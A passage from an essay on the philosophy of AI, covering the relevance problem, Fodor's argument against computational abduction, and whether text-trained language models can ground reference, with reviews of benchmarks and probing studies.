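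A model can weigh only what is in its input or what training has built into its weights, however the scores are adjusted. If the input doesn't mention the spoon in Ann's cup, the model may have learned that cups often contain spoons, but it has no information about this spoon. A model that works as an agent can bring new facts into its input by opening a file or using a camera, but it has to select where to look, which is Shanahan's problem of the banana and the mandolin again. Its training gives it some guidance, because it has learned what tends to matter in similar situations.

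### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a researcher in logic-based AI, proposed a test of common sense that used pronouns. In a typical item, the program must say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Answering correctly depends on the fact that a container must be larger than its contents, which the sentence doesn't state. Levesque hoped that changing a single word would defeat programs that relied on word statistics. He named the test after Terry Winograd, who had devised the first such pair of sentences. Winograd also wrote SHRDLU, a celebrated program that took orders about toy blocks. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he later lost faith in AI and taught Heidegger to his computer science students.

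At a public contest in 2016, the best program got 58% of the items right, not far above guessing. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on thousands of similar problems and reached 90% on the standard set of 273. They also built a harder test, WinoGrande, by filtering out items with statistical giveaways. People scored 94% on it, and the team's best model scored 79%. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 87.5%.

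Such giveaways weakened the original test. In one item, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the program must work out what the speaker needs to get "repaired" or "removed". It can answer correctly just because people repair roofs and remove fallen trees. Organisers of the challenge, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, accepted that machines had beaten it, but not that the machines had common sense. Still, success on the filtered items is hard to explain unless the models apply unstated facts to the right sentence. But the test sets an easy version of the relevance problem, since each item is a sentence or two long and offers only two answers.

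### Ten facts about a city

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested relevance more directly. Each of 13 models played a city guide and received a list of ten facts. The facts included a car broken down in the street, an apartment building that might collapse at any moment, a shopping mall giving away ice cream, and mimosa in bloom in a park. The model had to say which facts affected the route to the library and suggest a route. It then had to revise the route because the path near the café was closed and the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum. Each model answered five times, and each answer could earn up to 60 points.

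OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Most of the small open models scored 10 or less. Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters scored 5.4 in its basic version and 27.8 after training to follow instructions. That difference may have little to do with judging relevance, because a model trained only to continue text may continue the prompt instead of answering it.

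These scores are weak evidence. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and no human checked the grades. The test used only one scenario, and without a map nobody could judge whether a suggested route was good. The most serious weakness is that the prompt listed the ten candidate facts, whereas nobody had narrowed the world down to ten facts for R2D1. The test shows that the better models of early 2025 could sort a short list sensibly and revise a plan, which is more than Dennett's robots managed but much less than solving the relevance problem requires.

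### Keeping track of change

*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) returns to the older question of what an action changes. It tests GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on problems from three collections. In each problem, a model reads a description of a small world and a sequence of up to 19 actions, then answers questions about the result. The paper compares ordinary prompting with a method that calls the model separately for each action. In each call, the model receives the current state and a description of the possible actions, and must give the new state of every object.

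The method often helped. GPT-4o's accuracy at describing the state after the actions rose from 74% to 95% in a world of crates, trucks and hoists, but fell from 80% to 53% in a world where a robot visits places on a grid. Wu and Liu suspect that the long, complete list of connections between places in the grid world's description made the relevant facts harder to extract.

They sorted the mistakes into types and found that these matched three classical problems:

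- **The frame problem.** A model changed the state of objects that an action had not touched, or failed to update objects that it had.
- **The ramification problem**, which concerns indirect effects. When someone lifted one block off another, a model might not register that the lower block now had nothing on it.
- **The qualification problem**, which concerns the conditions an action depends on. A model overlooked the fact that these were satisfied, or added conditions of its own.

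Wu and Liu do not report how often each type of error occurred. They also found wrong answers in one benchmark's answer key and corrected those they could identify, so small differences between methods mean little. The types of error are more informative than the percentages. STRIPS left unaffected facts as they were, whereas a language model that writes out the whole state after each action has to copy every unchanged fact. Suppose there are 100 facts, and the model copies each one correctly 99.9% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get through 19 actions without a mistake only about 15% of the time. So nobody has to write frame axioms anymore, but the model may still miscopy the unchanged facts.

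A developer can reduce this risk by storing the state in an ordinary program and using the model only to identify changes. The model then has to identify indirect effects too, such as the spoon moving with the cup.

Longer inputs cause related problems. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews studies in which outdated information interfered with a model's use of newer updates, much more than it does in people, and others in which irrelevant text disrupted a model's reasoning. Some researchers think this happens because attention spreads too thinly on complex tasks, which is consistent with the softmax arithmetic above. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the studies are more useful for understanding how language models fail than for estimating how often current ones do.

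An agent on a long task faces the same difficulties with text it has produced itself, because its notes, old plans and error messages pile up in the input. It can still succeed. For the AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, the models had to choose among a vast number of known results and possible steps without being given a shortlist.

### Judgements that people had already made

A good objection to giving the models credit for all this is that people write down what they think matters. A recipe gives the oven temperature but not the colour of the kitchen walls, and a report of an accident mentions the ice on the road. The text that a model trains on therefore already contains people's judgements of relevance, and posttraining adds the preferences of human raters. On this view, a language model resembles a huge version of one of Minsky's frames, with millions of writers in place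 of the programmer. The objection is a new version of Dreyfus and Dreyfus's complaint that a network displays the intelligence of its designer.

This is largely right about where the ability comes from. Song and colleagues describe how models also pick up human biases from their training text, as one would expect if they learn what to notice from people. But where an ability comes from does not determine whether a system has it. Children also learn what matters from other people, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves thought that an intelligent being takes its goals from a culture.

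A better test is whether the inherited judgements carry over to cases that nobody has judged. Minsky's frames could not go beyond their lists, but a language model can combine what it has learned about allergies, goldenrod and racehorses even if no text has ever connected them. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are stronger evidence, since nobody knew beforehand which steps would matter. But mathematics is a favourable case, because people have documented it unusually well and a computer can check the result. The objection has more force where people rarely write down what they notice, as with the feel of a loose screw, or where a situation is so new that past writing is misleading.

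Language models respond to what matters to their users in conversation every day, without a body or a detailed model of one, so Dreyfus's claim about what such a machine would require was too strong. He could still say, perhaps rightly, that nothing matters *to* the model, but an assistant can respond to what matters to its user without having needs of its own.

Dreyfus's regress fails as an argument about all computers, because step 3 is false of neural networks. It remains a good objection to programs that must recognise every context by explicit rules, and symbolic AI never overcame it outside narrow domains. Programmers no longer have to write down what matters in each situation, but the relevance problem persists in the model, which can still overlook a relevant fact in a long input, look for information in the wrong place, or rely on learned patterns of attention that do not suit a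 new case. Such failures are also harder to foresee than before. The designer of a robot that used Reiter's axioms could tell from the axioms what the robot would ignore, whereas the developers of a language model find this out mainly by testing it.

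## Did Fodor show that computers cannot infer the best explanation?

Jerry Fodor thought that computers lacked a sense of relevance, and he also argued that computation of the usual kind could not account for how a thinker judges which hypothesis best explains the evidence. His argument carries weight because he had spent decades defending the view that thinking is computation. In the introduction to *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he still calls that view "by far the best theory of cognition that we've got", but he thinks it covers only part of the mind.

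Abduction is inference from evidence to the hypothesis that best explains it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who finds footprints by the window and a laptop missing. A burglary would explain both. So would a friend who borrowed the laptop and left through the window, but a burglary would also explain a broken lock. The conclusion is never certain, and an apologetic message from the friend would overturn it. The paper distinguishes weak abduction, which comes up with hypotheses, from strong abduction, which picks the best one.

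### Why thinking is not like seeing

Fodor's case goes back to his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which he summarised in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985). He held that perception is "encapsulated", meaning that it draws on a limited store of information whatever else the person knows. If a friend you trust jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink anyway. Two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing out and the other with arrowheads pointing in, still look unequal after you have measured them. An encapsulated system suits computation because it only has to search a small database.

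Thinking is different in two ways. It is isotropic, meaning that anything a person believes may turn out to bear on anything else. A detective may need to know about tides or the price of copper. Thinking is also Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs. If two hypotheses fit an experiment equally well, a scientist will prefer the one that leaves the rest of physics simpler. Fodor took science as his model. He thought that scientific discovery was ordinary thinking on a larger scale, and that nobody understood either.

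The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose work Fodor attacked in his 2000 book, thinks this model overstates what one person's reasoning can achieve. In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), he replies that science is the work of a whole community over millennia. One person's common sense does much less, so the gap between people and computer models may be smaller than Fodor supposed.

### No wind tomorrow

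The 2000 book turns this picture into an argument. Suppose you learn that there will be no wind tomorrow. This complicates your plans if you were going to sail to Chicago but not if you were going to drive, even though the thought is the same in both cases. A classical computer responds only to the form of its symbols, and a symbol has the same form wherever it occurs. Fodor asks how such a machine could respond to a thought's effect on your plans, which changes with the context.

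Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, set the argument out in ten steps, which reduce to seven:

1. A belief can make a theory or plan simpler or more complex, and this affects how people think.
2. By definition, the simplicity of a belief is whatever determines, for any theory you add it to, how much it complicates or simplifies that theory.
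3. So the simplicity of a belief affects how people think.
4. If thinking is classical computation, the simplicity of a belief must be the same in every context.
5. If it is the same in every context, the belief must change the complexity of every theory by the same amount.
6. But the same belief can complicate one theory greatly and another hardly at all.
7. So thinking is not, or not entirely, classical computation.

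Ludwig and Schneider call this the globality argument. If it is sound, no classical computer, however fast, can infer the best explanation, and no experiment is needed to show this.

### The same contribution, a different effect

Step 5 is false. A thing can make the same contribution everywhere and still have different effects, because the effect also depends on what is already there. Ludwig and Schneider give the example of a gram of matter. Adding it to the Moon hardly changes the Moon's size, but adding the same gram to a star on the brink of collapse may make the star shrink enormously.

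Fodor had come close to this point himself. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text makes an even word count odd and an odd one even. The sentence adds three words each time, and only its effect on whether the total is odd or even varies. Fodor accepted this about word counts but denied that simplicity works the same way. Ludwig and Schneider answer that his own definition implies that it does. If some feature of a belief determines its effect on *any* theory you add it to, that feature cannot itself change from one theory to the next. So if step 6 is true, step 5 is false, which is why they call the argument self-defeating.

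Fodor may just have worded his definition carelessly, so Ludwig and Schneider construct a second argument for him. It assumes that beliefs are simple or complex in the same sense as theories, and that these degrees of complexity add up as weights do. They refute the second assumption with an example in which a figure's complexity is its number of sides, so a single square always has a complexity of four. Three squares arranged in an L make a figure with six sides. Adding a fourth square in the corner of the L completes a larger square, which reduces the number of sides to four. Two squares side by side make a rectangle with four sides, but adding a square on top of one of them makes an L, which has six. The added square is the same in both cases, but its effect on complexity depends on the figure it joins. Anyone who knows the squares and their positions can still work out both results.

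Much the same is true of plans. A program can store "there will be no wind tomorrow" and "a sailing boat needs wind" as fixed strings of symbols. These imply that a plan to sail will fail, but not that a plan to drive will. The program can therefore treat the two plans differently without using symbols whose form depends on their neighbours.

Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, adds that simplicity is a property of the products of thinking, and that a process need not share the properties of its product. A snowflake is symmetrical, although each water molecule responds only to the conditions around it. Similarly, a person may end up with a fairly simple set of beliefs even if no step in their thinking involved checking the whole set.

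None of this proves that the mind is a computer. Ludwig and Schneider concede that thoughts might have some property that exists only in context and that no combination of fixed properties explains. They think this is unlikely, because scientists have not yet needed basic laws of that kind. Kepler's laws are about planets, for example, but physicists later derived them from laws that apply to any body. The globality argument still fails, because one of its premises was already false in 2000.

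### What it costs to find the best explanation

This refutation does not solve the relevance problem, which is the time it would take to check everything. Schneider, writing alone in *Yes, it does*, dismisses globality as a non-problem but treats relevance as a serious research issue. Fodor himself, in a 1991 reply that Wilson quotes, denied holding that a psychology of such thinking was impossible in principle, and said that "nothing helps until somebody gets some key ideas".

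Complexity theory makes the worry about time more exact. In *The Computational Complexity of Abduction* (1991), Tom Bylander and colleagues divide an abduction problem into four parts: the data to explain, the possible hypotheses, the data each combination of hypotheses would explain, and a ranking of combinations by plausibility. An explanation is a combination that accounts for all the data and includes no unnecessary hypotheses. With 30 hypotheses there are more than a billion combinations.

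They proved that the general problem is NP-hard and identified what makes it so. One cause is incompatibility. If some hypotheses rule out others, even finding out whether any explanation exists is NP-hard. Another is cancellation, as when one disease raises a patient's blood pressure and a second lowers it. Requiring the most plausible combination of hypotheses can also make the problem hard, even without incompatibility or cancellation.

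Some cases are easy, though. Suppose that hypotheses never conflict or cancel, that you can rank them from least to most plausible without ties, and that you prefer explanations with fewer and more plausible members. Then you can start by accepting all the hypotheses and go through them from the least plausible upwards, dropping each one that the rest can do without. Say the lawn is wet, the road is wet and there is mud on the kitchen floor:

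| Hypothesis, least plausible first | What it would explain | Can the others do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| A water main burst | Lawn, road | Yes, so drop it |
| Someone ran the sprinkler | Lawn | Yes, so drop it |
| The dog came in from the garden | Mud | No, so keep it |
| It rained | Lawn, road | No, so keep it |

The best explanation is that it rained and the dog came in. Finding it took four checks instead of a search through 16 combinations, and with 30 hypotheses it would take 30 checks.

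The outlook is worse outside such cases. *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* (2005) examines problems whose background knowledge is written in simple logic. If P ≠ NP, only one narrow class of logical languages allows an efficient method for every problem. In these languages, a rule can link two statements only by requiring them to have the same truth value or opposite ones. These languages cannot express that rain wets the lawn, because the lawn may also be wet when it has not rained.

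These are worst-case results, so they do not show that everyday abduction is hard, and they presumably apply to brains too. Nobody has shown that people reliably find the best explanation of anything complicated, and the history of medicine suggests that they don't. If people settle for a good explanation, a machine needs only to do the same to match them.

### Settling for a coherent story

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), by the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt, describes a method that finds good explanations but doesn't guarantee the best one. They treat choosing an explanation as sorting a set of elements, such as pieces of evidence and hypotheses, into those you accept and those you reject. If two elements fit together, you satisfy the constraint between them by accepting both or rejecting both. If they conflict, you satisfy it by accepting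 only one. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent sorting is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

In the earlier example of the missing laptop, the footprints, the loss and the broken lock count as facts. Each link between a hypothesis and a fact it explains has a weight of 1, and the conflict between the two hypotheses has a weight of 3.

| Accepted | Links satisfied | Conflict satisfied | Total |
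|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary only | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Friend only | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burglary comes out as the better explanation. With only two hypotheses you can try every sorting, but each further element doubles the number of sortings, and the general problem is NP-hard. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore looked at approximations, including a connectionist network in which each element is a unit. Units that fit together raise each other's activity, and units that conflict lower it. The program updates all the units repeatedly until they settle, then accepts the elements whose units have activity above zero. The network may settle on a sorting that is not the best. Another of their methods, which uses semidefinite programming, guarantees at least 87.8% of the highest possible total.

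The network is also a working counterexample to Fodor's view. Each unit responds only to the units connected to it, yet the final choice depends on how all the evidence and hypotheses fit together.

The model is more doubtful as a theory of how people reason. In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, Wright accuses Thagard and Verbeurgt of conceptual confusion because their model assumes that people make abductive inferences by computing the coherence function. If people use a shortcut that often gives a different answer, they are not computing that function, and we need another account of what they do compute. This is a fair objection to the model as psychology, but an engineer who only wants a machine to reach sensible conclusions can ignore it.

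A larger gap is that both the theorems and the network rely on somebody having already listed the hypotheses and decided which facts each would explain. The hard part of a detective's work is often thinking of the friend at all. Fodor asked how a thinker finds the few hypotheses worth considering among everything it knows, and that step comes before any of this mathematics.

### Did networks do any better?

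Pinker objects that Fodor attacked only one kind of computer. Fodor took the theory that the mind computes to mean that the mind works much like a Turing machine, which reads one symbol at a time. Machines that work in parallel, or with degrees of probability, also compute, so an argument against Turing-like machines is not yet a general argument against computers.

Fodor did not think that connectionism solved the problem. In his introduction he ranks the computational theory, with a good deal of innate structure added, far above "associationistic empiricism", the tradition in which the mind learns by linking ideas that occur together. As Pinker reports his view, connectionist and associationist systems respond only to collections of features and lack syntactic organisation. Abduction needs that organisation because weighing a belief in two theories requires the belief to be the same in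 both. We can ask whether "no wind tomorrow" would disrupt the sailing plan more than the driving plan only if the same thought can be part of both. Ludwig and Schneider explain that if a representation's identity depends on its surroundings, it changes whenever they do, so there is no longer one thing whose effects we can compare. Classical symbols seemed too rigid to respond to their context, but making representations depend on context seemed to prevent the same one from being used in different theories.

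The transformer, which came later, avoids both problems. A language model first represents the word "wind" with the same list of numbers in every text. Attention then mixes in information from earlier words, so after a few layers the list for "wind" in a text about sailing differs from the one in a text about driving. Fodor's locality premise therefore holds for the model's input but not for its later states. The fixed starting list makes "wind" the same word in both texts even though the later lists differ, which is very close to Ludwig and Schneider's constant contribution with a varying effect.

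Each multiplication in the network is still local, as a defender of Fodor could point out, because its result depends only on the two numbers multiplied. But a neuron also responds only to the signals that reach it, so if locality at that level ruled out abduction, brains couldn't do it either.

Fodor had considered a looser kind of computation that could take account of relations among many representations at once. According to Pinker, Fodor warned that such a machine would have to process implausibly large databases at once, perhaps everything it knew. That was a sensible worry in 2000. Some language models now process a million tokens together, using weights that contain what they learned in training. A model may still rely too much on the wrong facts, as the failures with long inputs showed, so sensitivity to context is necessary for good abduction but not sufficient.

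### Only the appearance of abduction?

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models have a "stochastic" core, meaning that they work by probabilities, and only appear to perform abduction. A model asked why a car might not start on a cold morning will suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then pick the battery as more likely. On their account, it is producing a probable continuation in the form of the countless explanations people have written, without weighing the candidates or testing them against reality. They also think that models explain too readily, offering an answer where a careful person would say that the evidence is not enough.

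They answer five objections. The first is that any comparison with abduction gives the model too much credit, because it infers nothing. They reply that they compare only its output with human reasoning, and that the resemblance is systematic because the training text is full of human explanations. Another objection is the opposite, that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. They answer that a model may have seen many similar problems and often fails when the format changes.

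Another objection is that abduction needs knowledge of causes, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues concede that text contains a vast amount of causal knowledge and that a model can name fire as a possible cause of smoke, though it has never pushed a cup off a table to see what happens. They also address the complaint that models' answers are often too incoherent to resemble explanations, pointing out that larger and better-trained models have greatly reduced the problem. Finally, someone might say that newer kinds of model will escape the argument. They reply that GPT-5.1, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, still produced its hidden reasoning one token at a time, and that needing to add an "abduction engine" to a model would confirm that the model had lacked one.

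Much of this is good advice to users, who should not mistake a fluent explanation for a tested one. It is weaker as an argument that models cannot perform abduction. It infers what a model is not doing from the fact that the model produces text using probabilities learned from text, and Millière and Buckner warn against that inference. Floridi and colleagues also say that a Bayesian network, a program that calculates the probabilities of causes from their effects, is "effectively performing" inference to the best explanation when it diagnoses a disease. Such a program has no body and no understanding of illness either. If it can still infer the best explanation, then neither relying on probability nor lacking understanding shows that a language model cannot. The remaining question is whether the model compares hypotheses in a way that tracks the evidence, which experiments can test.

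### Evidence from diagnosis and invented chatbots

Familiar examples like the car cannot show whether a model can infer the best explanation, since it could repeat one it has read. Older tests, in which a model chose between two explanations of a short story, cannot show this either. Models came close to human scores, but other researchers found that models can often pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question.

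Sohaib Imran, Rob Lamb and Peter Atkinson avoided this problem in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on the names and descriptions of invented chatbots, without any sample conversations. They then showed it replies in the style of one of these chatbots and asked which chatbot had written them. For at least one of the chatbots, GPT-4o gave the right name. To do this, it had to link the replies to a description it had seen only in training. The result is small and involves a very simple kind of abduction, but it is hard to argue that GPT-4o was repeating a common explanation, because nobody had ever written this one down.

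Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft set a harder test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player sees a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each at a price, before settling on a diagnosis. The player gets no list of possible diseases, and so must come up with hypotheses and decide what evidence would distinguish between them.

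OpenAI's o3, set up to play a panel of five doctors, got 80% of the cases right, and 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. One role kept a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chose the tests, and a third argued against the leading diagnosis. Practising doctors averaged 20%, but the comparison is unfair to them because they were generalists and had to work without search engines or other outside help. A language model graded the answers. Still, to reach 80%, the system had to abandon plausible first guesses when new results contradicted them, which is the testing stage that Floridi and colleagues say models lack. They could call the panel an augmentation, but the same model played every role, and it scored nearly as well without the panel, though it spent much more on tests.

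Models do worse when people have not already named the right hypothesis. *HypoBench* (2025), a set of tests by Haokun Liu and colleagues, includes artificial data based on rules the researchers chose, such as which students a fictional college admits. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain the data. When the researchers made the problems harder, the best combination of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the rules.

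The two results are fairly consistent. Textbooks list the diagnoses a doctor might consider, so a model that has read them mainly has to choose among hypotheses it already knows. For the rules of a fictional college, it has to come up with the hypotheses itself. The 38.8% figure dates from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, as the AI-generated proofs of November 2026 show. But a computer can check a proof, whereas a historian with one incomplete archive, or a doctor whose patient cannot have another test, has to choose an explanation without such a check. So does any model that advises them.

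## Can a system trained on text refer to the world?

When a language model suggests that a car won't start because the battery is weak, a reader takes "battery" to refer to the object under the bonnet. But the model learned the word from text and may never have been connected to a camera or a voltmeter. Two arguments suggest that such a model lacks referential grounding, the connection between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. John Searle's Chinese Room argument (1980) applies to every computer program, while Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) applies only to purely symbolic systems, and Harnad proposed a solution to it. Later writers often treated the two arguments as one, so an objection to purely symbolic systems came to look like an objection to all computers.

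### Searle's case against every program

Searle had in mind programs of the 1970s that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't mention this, and some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. In the Chinese Room, Searle himself follows such a program by hand in Chinese, and gives the right answers without knowing that they are about a hamburger. He later condensed the argument into three premises:

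1. A program consists only of formal operations on symbols.
2. Thoughts have content, meaning that they are about things.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not enough to produce content.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have thoughts. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as one. In 1990 he extended the argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of people who know no Chinese, each doing the work of one unit in the network.

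The argument depends on its third premise, which rests mainly on the intuition that nobody in the room understands Chinese. Some critics replied that the man is part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand. Others suggested giving the room a camera and robot arms. He answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols.

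The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the intuition itself in 1990. Suppose someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false, and the room stays dark only because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. A man leafing through a rulebook is also far slower than a brain, so our failure to see any understanding in the room may tell us little. The comparison leaves the third premise with much less support than Searle thought it had, though it doesn't show that programs can understand.

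### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. People who already speak another language might manage it, as codebreakers do, because they can guess what others are likely to write about. Someone with no language would look up a meaningless string and find it defined only by other meaningless strings.

Harnad aimed this argument at purely symbolic systems and proposed a hybrid instead. A neural network would learn from sensory input to pick out horses and stripes, and would attach a symbol to each. The symbolic part could then define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and the system could recognise the first zebra it met. Harnad therefore thought that a machine with the right senses could have grounded words. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) explains why he does not go as far as Searle. Searle could replace a chatbot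 by carrying out its program, since the same program can run on anything, but he could not replace a robot this way, because seeing and grasping are physical processes as well as computations.

The dictionary argument spread to other systems partly because Harnad had presented it as a development of Searle's. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that a version of the problem remains for language models trained on text alone. These models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and learn them from data, but swapping symbols for numbers does not in itself connect either to the world. Harnad agrees, and in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to their first draft, he adds that the numbers are just more symbols.

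This is consistent with what he wrote in 1990, because his solution depended on the senses, and the network was a good way of connecting them to symbols. His argument still applies only to systems that receive nothing but symbols, a restriction that is easily overlooked. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), for example, the philosopher Florin Cojocariu traces a single question, how to bridge the gap between representations and the world, from Searle and Harnad to language models. A reader who learns the problem in that form may not realize that Harnad thought a robot could solve it.

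### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller made the best-known version of the argument as applied to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things they discuss, but it learns the patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus couldn't help her.

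In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. Because text contains only the expressions, they argued that a system trained on text alone has no way to recover what speakers intend.

The story combines a claim of principle with a prediction that a system trained on form alone will fail when a request requires it to connect words with a new situation. GPT-2 gave useless replies to the message about the bear, but current models give sensible advice. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models also give plausible answers about how to build a coconut catapult, another of Bender and Koller's examples.

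A defender could object that these models have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only the islanders' chat. That is true, but Bender and Koller's claim was about form in any quantity, and their story gave the octopus very little. The prediction has been refuted, but not the claim of principle, because a machine might give good advice about bears even if its words had no meaning of their own. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the islanders may never notice the switch, yet the messages still seem to many people to mean nothing to the octopus.

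### What a learner could work out from assertions

William Merrill and colleagues (2021) tried to replace such intuitions with a proof in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started from the fact that people mostly write what they believe, so text contains clues about which expressions are equivalent. They idealised this by letting a learner ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always get a true answer. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that preserves these equivalences, which Merrill and colleagues call emulating the language's meaning.

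The learner can work out which expressions are equal if every expression has the same value in every context, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression with the same value. For example, "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" might both get the label "4". But the learner still does not know that "4" stands for a number, because any set of things with the same pattern of equivalences would fit just as well.

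Emulation can be impossible when an expression's value depends on its context. In a simplified example, the expression is "n is below the limit", each context supplies a different n, and no expression in the language gives the limit. A learner that has asked about every n up to a million cannot tell a limit of ten million from no limit. However many questions it asks before settling on a representation, that representation will be wrong for some language.

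Natural language depends heavily on context, as with "I" and "here", so Merrill and colleagues concluded that assertions do not contain enough information to emulate its meaning fully. The result is sound, but it requires the learner to be right about every context in every language of a certain class. Sight would not help the learner in the example, because an observer who could check the limit directly for each n would still check only finitely many. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the limits of learning from a finite sample than about the need for senses. It also does not establish how close a learner can get, which has to be tested by experiment.

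### Colours, game boards and cities

A network trained on text can have an internal structure that resembles the world's only if the text contains information about the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) looked for such a structure by comparing the distances between colour words inside language models with the distances between the colours themselves, on a scale designed to match human perception. The two sets of distances corresponded much more closely than chance would predict, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

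In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick asked how much help a model needs to connect its words to something outside ordinary text. They showed GPT-3 a few grids of digits in which the position of a 1 illustrated a word such as "left", then tested it on related words such as "right". They did the same with colour names and the numeric codes computers use for them. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, with 175 billion parameters, could often extend the mapping to words that were not in the examples. It could have memorised the usual colour codes, so the researchers also rotated the whole colour space, which changes every code but keeps the relations between colours. The model did much better with the rotated codes than with codes assigned at random.

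The board game Othello allows a cleaner test, because researchers can control all of the network's training data. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, each given as a list of squares with no description of a board. After training, only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

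A probe shows only that the information is there, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity to represent a different board, and its predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. Memorising games could not explain the result. When Li's team retrained the network without any game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, it still made almost no illegal moves in games that began that way. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

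Othello has strict rules and a tiny vocabulary, but Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied models trained on ordinary text in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They fed the names of tens of thousands of places to Meta's Llama 2 models, fitted a simple linear formula to estimate latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity, and tested it on names they had held back. The formula accounted for about 91% of the variation in position for places around the world, but less than half for places within New York City. A similar formula for a historical figure's year of death accounted for over 80% of the variation.

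However, a model can perform well without having an accurate internal map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models gave valid routes nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Text-trained networks can therefore build internal models of what the text describes, but they don't always do so, and testing the models only on ordinary journeys would not have revealed the difference.

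### Do words and pictures have the same shape?

Researchers have also compared networks trained on text with separate networks trained on images. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each caption, they found the ten others that a language model represented most similarly, and for each picture, the ten others that a vision model did. They measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign that language and vision models are converging on one description of reality. The highest overlap was about 16%, far above the 1% expected by chance but also far from complete.

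In 2025 Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried to match words to pictures without any captions. They gave their program the distances between categories in a language model and the distances between the same categories in a vision model, but not which corresponded to which. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "lorry" in both models, the program can identify all three from that pattern alone. Ten categories allow more than 3.6 million pairings. The program found the right one in many cases, although success depended on choosing categories with distinctive distances.

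More recent work supports a weaker claim than Huh's. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the large-scale convergence disappeared. Text and image models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

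Even a perfect match would not establish reference, because different things can share a structure. The activity inside the Othello network fits a board with black and white discs, but it would fit one with red and green discs equally well. In the experiment with place names, the researchers supplied the true coordinates needed to interpret the numbers as locations. Resemblance also runs both ways, whereas reference does not. Paris resembles a map of Paris but doesn't refer to it. A structural match does show that text contains far more information about the world than the octopus story suggests, but explaining why a state is *about* something requires a further theory.

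### Five kinds of grounding

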